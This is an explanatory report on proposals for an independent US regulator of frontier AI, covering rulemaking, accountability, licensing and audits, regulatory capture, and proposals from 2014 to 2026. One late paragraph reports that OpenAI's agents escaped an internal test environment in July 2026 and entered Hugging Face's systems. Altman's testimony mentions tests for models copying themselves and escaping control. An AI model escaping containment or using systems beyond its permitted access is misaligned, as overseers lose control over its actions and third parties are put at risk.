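# Proposals for an independent expert AI regulator and its democratic accountability

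## What an expert regulator is and how it answers to the public

An expert regulator is a public body, staffed by specialists, that a legislature empowers to make rules, issue licences or enforce a statute. Most rich countries have one for medicines, one for aviation and one for nuclear power. Since at least 2017 scholars, companies and legislators have proposed one for artificial intelligence, and more recently for frontier models in particular. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Some proposals would create little more than a register of models. Others would bar companies from releasing a model until the agency had examined and approved it. In either case voters would not elect the people in charge, and much of the argument about an AI regulator concerns who could overrule those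 officials.

The United States has not settled whether to create an expert AI regulator. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI in September 2026, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may try to legislate, though Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry. Any agency they create will work within administrative law that is much older than AI.

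### One rule, from statute to courtroom

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers of frontier models to test, before release, how much each model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The law also bans the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A new agency must design the test and decide what "unreasonable risk" means. This is delegation, in which a legislature gives another body the power to fill in or apply a law, and it is routine. LSU Law's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* gives the example of Congress telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the sale of food packed in insanitary conditions, which leaves the FDA to decide how many insect parts a pound of butter may contain.

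In a draft, the agency's staff propose giving two groups of volunteers with no laboratory training a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. One group would have the model and internet access, and the other would have only internet access. If the first group's success rate were more than ten percentage points higher, the developer could not release the model.

Since 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office within the president's budget staff, has reviewed drafts of most agencies' important rules before the public sees them. It checks whether a rule's benefits justify its costs and whether the rule fits the president's policy, and it asks other agencies for their views, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The 2021 edition of that brief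 said independent agencies were exempt from this review, but the July 2026 edition mentions no such exemption.

Next the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the terms of the proposed rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days, and the agency must review the comments. Comments can expose a badly designed test. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compared the advice on pandemic pathogens that students had obtained from chatbots in 2023 with Wikipedia and found the pointers substantially similar. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison still supports a good objection to any test that measures only what a model can tell an amateur. An agency whose test had no comparison group using only the internet would have to answer that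 objection.

The agency then publishes the final rule, with a statement of its basis and purpose and its replies to the comments. With some exceptions, the rule cannot take effect for another 30 days. After that, it binds companies as a statute would. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that an agency making such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". If a developer releases a model without the test, the agency can demand its records and seek whatever penalty Congress provided.

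The developer can also sue. A court may strike the rule down on four grounds, and the imaginary rule is exposed on all of them:

- It may be arbitrary, if the agency never explained why it chose ten points and not five.
- It may exceed the agency's authority, if the staff added a test for cyberattacks when Congress had mentioned only biology. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges settle the meaning of the statute for themselves.
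- It may infringe a constitutional right. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the litigation that AI laws would attract, treats the First Amendment, which protects speech, as one source of such claims.
- It may break the required procedure, if the agency skipped the notice or ignored the comments.

An agency can sometimes avoid this procedure. It can issue guidance without notice or comment, and it can go straight to a final rule where the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". But Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) points out that an agency must generally repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to make it, so a new agency head who dislikes the testing rule cannot simply delete it.

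### Why legislatures delegate, and the objection

The first reason the Congressional Research Service gives for delegating to agencies is that they have technical expertise and can settle the details of programmes that Congress has only outlined. Few legislators could design the volunteer trial described above, or tell whether a company had rigged it.

Speed matters too, particularly for AI. Guha and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers get a large model's abilities from a smaller one, so a legal threshold fixed by size or computing power soon fails to cover the models it was meant for. Both houses of Congress and the president must agree to change a threshold written into a statute, while an agency can change one in its own rules without new legislation. The agency process still takes time, since the usual comment period and the wait before a rule takes effect add up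 to about two months, not counting drafting and White House review.

A third reason for independence is continuity across elections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says governments set up legally independent regulators partly to signal commitment to goals that outlast a political cycle. Political control can change sharply within one cycle. The November 2026 US elections, for example, replaced a Republican Congress with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would be hard to plan around a testing programme that needed a new vote after every such change.

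Critics have long complained that delegation lets unelected officials make law. The Congressional Research Service says, more mildly, that the people who write regulations are "not as directly accountable to the electorate" as members of Congress, and that their rules may depart from what Congress intended. It suggests writing more precise statutes, which leave agencies less to decide, but this gives up the benefits of delegation. If Congress writes the ten-point line into the law, voters know whom to blame for it, but only Congress can change it when the test becomes outdated. A broader standard such as "unreasonable risk" lets the agency keep up with the technology, but it also leaves the agency to make the decision that voters might care about most. Defenders of delegation point out that Congress can always amend the law or cancel the rule, though that power is worth less when Congress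 is too divided to pass anything.

### The channels of accountability

An agency answers to Congress, the president, the courts and the public through separate channels. The table shows what each channel can correct and its limits.

| Channel | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| The statute's wording | Congress can widen or narrow the agency's power, or order it to issue a rule | Problems that Congress did not foresee, until it legislates again |
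| Appointment and dismissal | A new head can change the agency's priorities and its use of discretion | Rules already in force, which stay until the agency repeals them properly |
| Budget | Congress can bar spending on writing or enforcing a given rule | A badly designed rule: withholding money stops it but does not improve it |
| Legislative hearings | Members can extract facts and put officials on the record | Anything, by themselves: a hearing has no binding force |
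| Repeal of rules | Congress can overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution under the Congressional Review Act | A single flaw, since the resolution removes the whole rule; and the president can veto it |
| Courts | Judges can strike down an unlawful or unexplained rule and order overdue action | A lawful, well-explained rule that is merely unwise |
| Public comment and published reasons | Outsiders can catch errors before a rule binds anyone, and judges get a record to review | A decision on which the agency has heard the objections and disagrees |

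Most of these powers are better at stopping an agency than at making it act. A budget ban, a repeal resolution and a successful lawsuit all leave fewer rules than before. If an agency fails to act, the remedies are a new statute, a new head, or a court order against unreasonable delay, which a judge can issue only where the law requires the agency to act. This matters for AI because critics fear both a regulator that blocks harmless models and one that approves dangerous ones. If the regulator approved dangerous models, hearings would be the tool Congress could use most readily. The incoming Democrats plan to use hearings freely, and Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking about how many subpoenas his party will issue.

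### Registration, licensing, approval and audit

People who call for an "AI licence" often mean different things. Asking what a company must wait for before it acts helps distinguish these meanings.

Under registration, a company files information with the government and keeps it up to date, but doesn't have to wait for approval. For AI, most proposals include a database of developers and of each model's design, size and training, with a ban on unregistered models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts such a register as part of the infrastructure a state needs before it can make and apply rules. Registration is a light burden, but companies can neglect it. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting requirements, and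 officials avoided punishing anyone.

Licensing companies goes further. A company needs a permit to carry on the activity, and the agency can refuse or withdraw it. The agency judges the firm as a whole, much as a medical board judges a doctor rather than each operation. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a charter, renewable each decade, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Firms worth $1 billion or more would have to get theirs from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority. The drawback is that permits keep newcomers out, which gives established firms a reason to shape the terms.

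Approval regulation applies to the product, so a company may not sell or use a model until the agency has reviewed the evidence about it and approved it, as the FDA does with new drugs. Jayapal would add this requirement for high-risk systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group, sees the appeal of making companies vet their systems before release but warns that the process could become "check-box certification". Guha and colleagues point out that engineers can design crash tests because they know what crashes look like, but nobody knows every use of a general-purpose model when it is new. Developers also update their models constantly, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new application.

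An audit after the fact checks a company's systems or claims against a standard without holding anything up, and the company faces consequences if they fall short. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would have outside evaluators review developers regularly, but only a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, could halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Audits need an agreed standard. When New York City ordered bias audits of AI hiring tools, it twice put off enforcement because so many people asked what the audits had to contain. It also matters who pays the auditor. In accounting, an independent auditor takes no money from the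 client beyond the audit fee, and a stricter rule would bar even that.

The names of regulatory schemes can be misleading. Under American law, the Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs their costs and benefits first, so registration is a form of approval. A disclosure requirement can also be so expensive that it works as a ban on small firms.

### Independence from whom?

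An agency is independent of the industry it regulates if its officials do not depend on the companies for money, careers or information. It is independent of the president or minister if they cannot freely dismiss its leaders or tell them what to decide. American lawyers use "independent agency" only in this second sense. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* lists industry, government and politicians as parties with strong incentives to sway a regulator, but a safeguard against one does little to guard against another. For example, commissioners with secure fixed terms might all come from AI companies and expect to return to them, while a minister might be able to sack the head of an office whose staff may never take an industry job.

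Independence from the president weakens voters' control over a regulator, since they can punish a president for what an agency does under presidential control. Independence from AI companies does not, since nobody votes for a company. In the United States, the Supreme Court largely removed the protection against dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Even where that protection survives, regulators are still involved in politics. OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) describes ministries as responsible for policy, parliaments as approving it, and regulators as working in between.

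When independence from the industry fails, the result is regulatory capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University, in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. By this definition, neither a single lenient decision nor a regulator's ordinary incompetence is capture. The "public interest" is hard to define, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well where the statute is clear, but a phrase like "unreasonable risk" is vague. If companies persuaded the imaginary agency to raise its line from ten points to thirty, a critic would have trouble using that phrase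 to prove capture.

Observers allege regulatory capture far more often than they demonstrate it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as evidence of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and offers no direct evidence of what the commission did. They still regard capture as a real threat, and think good design can limit it.

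### Risk assessment and risk tolerance

Expertise equips a regulator better for some decisions than for others. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker will accept, which is a judgement of value as well as of fact. American regulators have worked with a version of this distinction since the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Its first recommendation, as the council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts, was to keep risk assessment conceptually separate from risk management, the choice of what to do about the risk. The Red Book also recommended that agencies publish their assessments before making decisions and have outside scientists review them.

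Suppose that in the volunteer trial 14% of people with the model complete the task, against 6% of people without it. That eight-point gap is a risk assessment, and scientists who doubt it can repeat the trial with more volunteers. The model passes only because the agency set the limit at ten points, and no trial, however large, can show that ten is the right limit. Someone who expects the same model to speed up cancer research may find ten too strict, while someone who thinks mainly of a pandemic may want a limit of zero. In the imaginary law, Congress left the choice of limit to the agency's scientists, along with the design of the trial. It could instead have set the limit in the statute and left the scientists only to measure the risk.

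## From a robotics commission to a licence for frontier models, 2014–2024

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal agency that would not have set limits on risk. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, his paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opens with Toyota drivers' complaints that their cars sped up by themselves. The federal road-safety agency found floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts suspected the software, which the agency lacked the expertise to check. It asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo did not think the government could keep borrowing NASA engineers whenever a product contained complicated code.

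Legislators also had trouble with definitions. When Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, it defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence replaces the human operator in any respect. That definition covered cars with automatic crash-avoidance systems, so the law would have imposed heavy duties on cars already on sale. Nevada had to repeal and replace the definition.

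Calo proposed a commission in which a few engineers and computer scientists would work beside experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring industry and academics together, and file briefs in court cases in which complex software was central. He thought it "highly undesirable" to give the commission enforcement powers so early in the technology's development. But he rejected leaving the work to existing advisory bodies, because he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate later if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting.

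Under this plan, existing agencies, legislatures and courts would still have decided what was too dangerous, but with better information. That would have helped Nevada, but it would have helped less with another of Calo's examples, the "cognitive radio", which picks its own frequency and can borrow the emergency services' channels while they are idle. The Federal Communications Commission had studied these radios for ten years while existing users such as the Navy objected that the risk of interference was too high. Even with good advice, the agency would still have had to choose how much interference to tolerate.

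### Liability as the reason to certify

In 2016 Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency's decisions would have legal force, but it still could not ban systems. Developers seeking a certificate would submit their complete source code, a description of their test environments, and the test results. The agency's staff would then run their own tests. Certification would be voluntary, but uncertified systems would carry a much greater legal risk.

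If a warehouse robot's control software injured a worker and the agency had certified that software, she would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the software was uncertified, she would need to prove only that it caused the injury. She could also collect full damages from any company in the supply chain, including the shop that sold the robot, and that company would then have to recover the money from the others. Distributors would therefore have a strong reason to refuse uncertified products. If the makers of a certified system had gone bankrupt, the agency would pay the victim from a fund.

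Scherer divided the work according to what he thought each institution did well. Congress would set the goals that AI be safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. He thought elected members had the best claim to choose an acceptable level of risk, but he doubted they would do it carefully. He noted that after the 2012 elections, the Democrats' congressional campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time party leaders expected them to give to hearings and votes.

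A board of governors, nominated by the executive and approved by the legislature, would write the rules. Specialist staff would judge individual systems, and courts would handle claims for damages. Scherer doubted that the specialists would be easy to find. While a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry, and experts in current methods may be poor judges of the next ones.

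The agency would define "artificial intelligence", and so set the limits of its own authority, but the legislature would have to ratify the definition and every change to it. This unusual check would stop the agency from quietly extending its authority, but it would also bring back the delay that delegation was supposed to avoid, at the point where the technology changes fastest.

Since no one could forbid a sale, each company would have decided for itself whether its product was worth the legal risk. This arrangement works tolerably for robots that injure one worker at a time, but badly for a harm larger than the company's assets, because a firm that will be bankrupt either way loses nothing more when the damage doubles. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a regime like the FDA's might be necessary.

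### Tutt's graded powers

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) argued for that stronger regime. Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department writing in his own name, wanted one federal agency with final authority over the safety of algorithms, whatever product contained them. The agency would first sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, on a scale from a fixed list of instructions, which he called a "white box", up to a program that could improve itself. Most would fall at the bottom and face no federal scrutiny.

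For algorithms higher up the scale, the agency could set performance standards, require disclosure of anything from a short description to full technical details, or, for the most dangerous, require approval before sale. Approval could carry conditions. For example, the agency might approve a self-driving algorithm only as cruise control on highways. A company that marketed it for city streets would face penalties, much as a drug company does when it promotes a medicine for an unapproved use.

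Tutt based his case for acting early on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid that it had not tested, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. It tightened the rules on trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in thousands of children around the world. Tutt expected the regulation of algorithms to follow the same pattern, and proposed creating the agency before a disaster happened. People later disputed whether software is enough like a drug for the comparison to hold.

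The agency would have had a broad mandate to keep "unacceptably dangerous" algorithms off the market, and it would have decided which ones were too dangerous. Under Tutt's sample standards, a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads in 2012. A hiring algorithm could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, a margin borrowed from existing guidelines on employment discrimination. These examples suggest that the agency would have adopted levels of risk or unfairness that society already tolerated. This would have spared it from having to set those levels itself, though one could reasonably ask why a machine should be allowed to kill as many people as human drivers do. The method also requires a human record for comparison, and none exists for a model that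 might help amateurs make pathogens.

Tutt knew that an agency with such broad power might come under the industry's influence, but he thought the alternative, with authority scattered among the states and a dozen federal agencies, was "likelier to be incoherence and inaction".

### Private regulators under public licence

Three years later Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took up Scherer's concern that governments cannot hire enough of the right people. They proposed a market of private regulators that would hire them instead. In the system described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and they devise their own ways of reaching those outcomes.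 Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, but may switch to another.

A private regulator might, for example, collect driving data from a carmaker, use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour, and require software changes or fine the company. Private regulators would compete on price and convenience but not, in theory, on leniency, because the government would measure results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark and Hadfield also hoped that experts inside AI companies would leave to found regulatory businesses, and suggested OpenAI's safety and policy team as a candidate.

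They acknowledge that a private regulator is paid by the companies it polices, so the two might cooperate to cheat on the government's goals. They cite two failures of broadly similar hybrid arrangements, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. They also admit that the market needs enough customers, and that competition between regulators would be hard to keep up if only two or three companies made a given type of AI. Frontier models come close to that condition.

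Government would still have chosen how much risk to tolerate, unlike under industry self-regulation, but it would have had to express that choice as something it could measure. Car crashes are frequent enough to count. With a rare catastrophe, a careless private regulator could avoid one for years by luck, so the government would need to test the regulator's methods directly. Clark and Hadfield expect such tests, for instance officials trying to break into a drone's software. To run them, officials would need much of the expertise that the scheme was proposed to address a shortage of.

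Hadfield and Clark restated the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (April 2023), by which time Clark was at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. They repeated that lawmakers and regulators lacked the knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, and that relying too much on self-regulation left companies unaccountable to those demands. Most of the attention that spring, however, went to a more familiar instrument, the licence.

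### The licensing proposals of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Calo, Scherer and Tutt had written mostly about software inside particular products, like cars, drones and trading systems. Now one model could do many things for anyone with an internet connection, and only a few companies could afford to build the best ones. Having so few developers made it easier to decide whom to regulate, but the range of uses made it harder to decide which ones a regulator should test for.

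On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He wanted the standards to include tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter requirements. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

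The other two witnesses were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, who also favoured a new agency, and Christina Montgomery of IBM, who did not. Montgomery thought Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that existing agencies could do this. The hearing did not settle who would be competent to run a licensing body. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified, Altman answered that he loved his current job. Critics soon charged that any such agency would end up serving the companies that had asked for it.

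Altman had sketched the agency in a few sentences. That July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defined frontier models by their potential for dangerous capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. It gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is in use; and models spread quickly, since others can copy, steal or reproduce them.

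They then proposed three building blocks. The government would need a process for setting safety standards that involved experts and affected groups. It would need registration and reporting rules, so that officials knew which models companies were training and what their tests had found. And it would need a way to make companies comply, which might be a supervisory authority with power to punish breaches, or a licence requirement for releasing or even developing a frontier model. The initial standards would cover risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessment, and monitoring after release.

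The plan puts the work in a sensible order, since an official can't judge a model without knowing it exists. It leaves the tolerated level of risk to be set when the standards are written, and does not propose a figure.

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short outline for legislation. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage their risks and data, test models before deployment, and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and it would work with state attorneys general and follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. People harmed by AI could also sue.

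Within four months of Altman's testimony, the senators had turned the licence into a bipartisan proposal. Their version covered more than the largest models and added safeguards against the industry that Altman had not proposed. They listed what a licensed company must do, but left for later the hardest question, which was how dangerous a model would have to be for the body to refuse it a licence.

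### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In the spring of 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published the full text of a bill that would have given an AI regulator more power than any earlier detailed draft. The group's page introducing the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the bill to a 284-page plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, although the group did not agree with all of the plan. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would regulate potentially dangerous systems, monitor AI hardware, and hold emergency powers against imminent threats. Companies that broke the rules would face civil and criminal liability, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

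The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* and described its four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions, while developers would have to check medium-concern systems every month for gains in capability. High-concern systems would need a permit and safeguards, and systems at the highest level would need more safeguards. Applications that clearly deserved a fast track would get one.

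The administration would have decided on permits by holistic judgement, guided by scoring rubrics, rather than by a fixed list of requirements. Mowshowitz thought much of this needed better specification. There is a case for leaving it loose, since companies can train a model to pass a known checklist, and the checklist will be out of date within a year or so. But applicants then cannot tell in advance what would be enough, and courts have few clear standards to hold the agency to. Congress would have set the levels of concern and defined terms such as "frontier AI system", while officials would have decided case by case what was too dangerous within the top two levels.

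The emergency powers need the tightest checks, because an agency uses them when there is least time to argue. The FRONTIER Act of 2026, a later bill with a much narrower reach, sets out detailed checks of this kind. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer under an emergency order could demand a rapid hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Federal courts in Washington could then review it, and Congress would receive a copy of each order.

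The Center for AI Policy later reduced the discretion its proposed agency would have. Its *Model Legislation*, published in April 2025, would base permits on independent private audits, which brought the bill closer to the division of labour that Clark and Hadfield had suggested. In December 2024, senators had introduced a bill for an AI Safety Review Office, concerned only with national security. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the office could have stopped the deployment of risky models and that the bill is now defunct.

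### Which legal assumptions have failed

All of these proposals up to the spring of 2024 were written while *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, required American judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, weeks after the Center for AI Policy published its bill.

Tutt's agency would lose the most from the end of *Chevron* deference. Its mandate to stop "unacceptably dangerous" algorithms was deliberately broad, and under *Chevron* courts would usually have accepted its reading of those words. Judges would now decide what they mean, or at least how much room Congress had left the agency to decide. The agency's crash statistics would be safer, because courts still review technical findings leniently. The oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined would have the same difficulty with "sophisticated"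 models unless Congress defined the term. The Center for AI Policy's bill included definitions, so it would have relied less on deference. Scherer's ratified definition of AI would be the least vulnerable, because it would have the legislature's authority. Calo's commission would have had no rules to defend, and judges could still give its briefs whatever weight they deserved.

Independence from the president has fared worse. Scherer wanted his agency kept out of electoral politics, and cited as examples the governors of the Federal Reserve and the members of the energy commission, whom a president could dismiss only for cause. Tutt admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director with the same protection. A federal appeals court ruled that structure unconstitutional in 2016, before Tutt's article came out, and he added a footnote accepting that an independent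 agency might need to be led by a commission instead. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the option of an independent commission has largely gone as well.

"Independent" in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline now has a narrower meaning. Congress can still forbid officials to hold shares in AI companies, but it can no longer count on protecting them from dismissal by a president who wants a licence granted. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators would be partly protected, because they are not officials and a president could not dismiss them. But a government agency would license them, and a president could replace its head with someone more willing to revoke their licences on the grounds the statute allowed.

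## The charge that a licensing agency would be captured by AI companies, 2023–2026

Within eight weeks of Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023, three essays had attacked the licensing he asked for. All three warned of regulatory capture, but not all in the same sense. One fear was that the biggest companies would shape rules that smaller ones could not afford to follow. Another was that whoever granted or held the licences would have too much power. Researchers have since studied how AI companies influence policy, and their findings support the general worry about capture more than the specific account given in 2023.

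### The objections to a licence

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued for relying on existing agencies. The usual reason for creating an agency, they wrote, is specialist knowledge. They accepted that all AI systems share some technical foundations, but argued that judging AI in transport takes different knowledge from judging it in policing or music, and that dozens of agencies already have that knowledge. An agency in charge of every use of AI would, in their view, become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress. They also thought that a regulator that oversees a single industry runs the highest risk of capture, because the agency and the industry both dislike disruption. Companies that helped write the first rules would gain from raising their rivals' costs.

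Giving the agency a narrower remit would weaken the complaint about expertise but strengthen the one about capture. The expertise complaint applies to a body like the one Tutt proposed, which would have covered algorithms in any product. It applies much less to a small office that only tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, since a road-safety agency has no reason to know whether a model can help someone break into a bank's computers. But that small office would oversee the kind of narrow industry that Thierer and Chilson consider easiest to capture.

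Thierer and Chilson also expected many official audits to be obsolete before anyone finished them, because companies update AI systems every week or even every day. In their view, each required sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to block a product, and developers might move abroad. Thierer calls his general principle "permissionless innovation", which the R Street Institute describes as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. A licence that covered only new frontier models would exempt most weekly updates, but an official would still have to decide when an update is big enough to count as a new model.

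In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a government could enforce a licence at all. Malicious developers would not apply for one, so officials would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. That gets harder each year because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, it became 44 times cheaper to train an image classifier to the same performance. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips running for 60 days. That estimate is correct at the lowest cloud price they quote, $1.44 per chip per hour, but at the highest, $4.10, the cost would be about $2.3 million.

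Kapoor and Narayanan thought a licence for the most powerful models would gain a few years at most. In that time, they argued, a handful of companies would control the technology, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products built on the same model, and a few firms would decide what people could discuss with a chatbot. They called the lobbying for a licence a form of capture in itself, because companies that won one could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

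A licence that nobody can enforce will not shut out many competitors, unless start-ups and universities obey the law while criminals ignore it, which is a plausible result of weak enforcement. The falling cost of older models also matters less if the licensing threshold rises with the frontier. The few years of delay from licensing might be well worth having if software makers used them to fix the flaws that a new model could find, but would be worth little otherwise.

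In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, was most concerned that licensing would concentrate power. He argued that a company with the full model can study it, retrain it and use it for anything, while its customers get only a restricted service. Licensing would widen that gap by making newcomers ask permission before they could match the leaders. An "undemocratic licensing board" would decide who could build the strongest models, and might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead, because he believed that developing a model harms nobody until somebody uses it. Under his proposal, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and officials would secure equipment such as DNA printers.

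That last claim looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). One could call an internal test a use, but a law about what customers do with released models would not have covered it. Power has also become concentrated without licensing. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough money to compete with them. Howard's worry about concentrated power is still reasonable, but it now applies to the companies' decisions as well as a future board's,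 and voters have even less say over the companies.

Guha and colleagues ask whether a licence would reduce the harm it targets. They use "mismatch" for a rule that companies could obey without making the harm less likely, and "value conflict" for cases where reaching one goal undermines another. They recall that when a biotechnology company announced a life form with a computer-designed genome in 2010, Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home, which did not happen. They suggest that if open models are multiplying faster than laboratories and suppliers of raw materials, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may work better against biological weapons. Licensing only models would then burden developers for little gain in safety.

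This argument is good when an attacker needs physical materials. A cyberattack needs only computers, so there is no laboratory to guard, and the case for controlling the model itself is stronger. Guha and colleagues also warn that heavy registration rules could hamper academic and open-source researchers, who have produced much of what the public knows about large models. If the rules stopped that research, the regulator would depend even more on the companies.

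### What experts and news reports say about capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts worked in the United States and a few in Britain or the European Union. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

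| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
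| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be seen with famous chief executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Companies pay for articles and co-host events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promises money to like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies send comments on the same federal framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be slowing the work of standards bodies |

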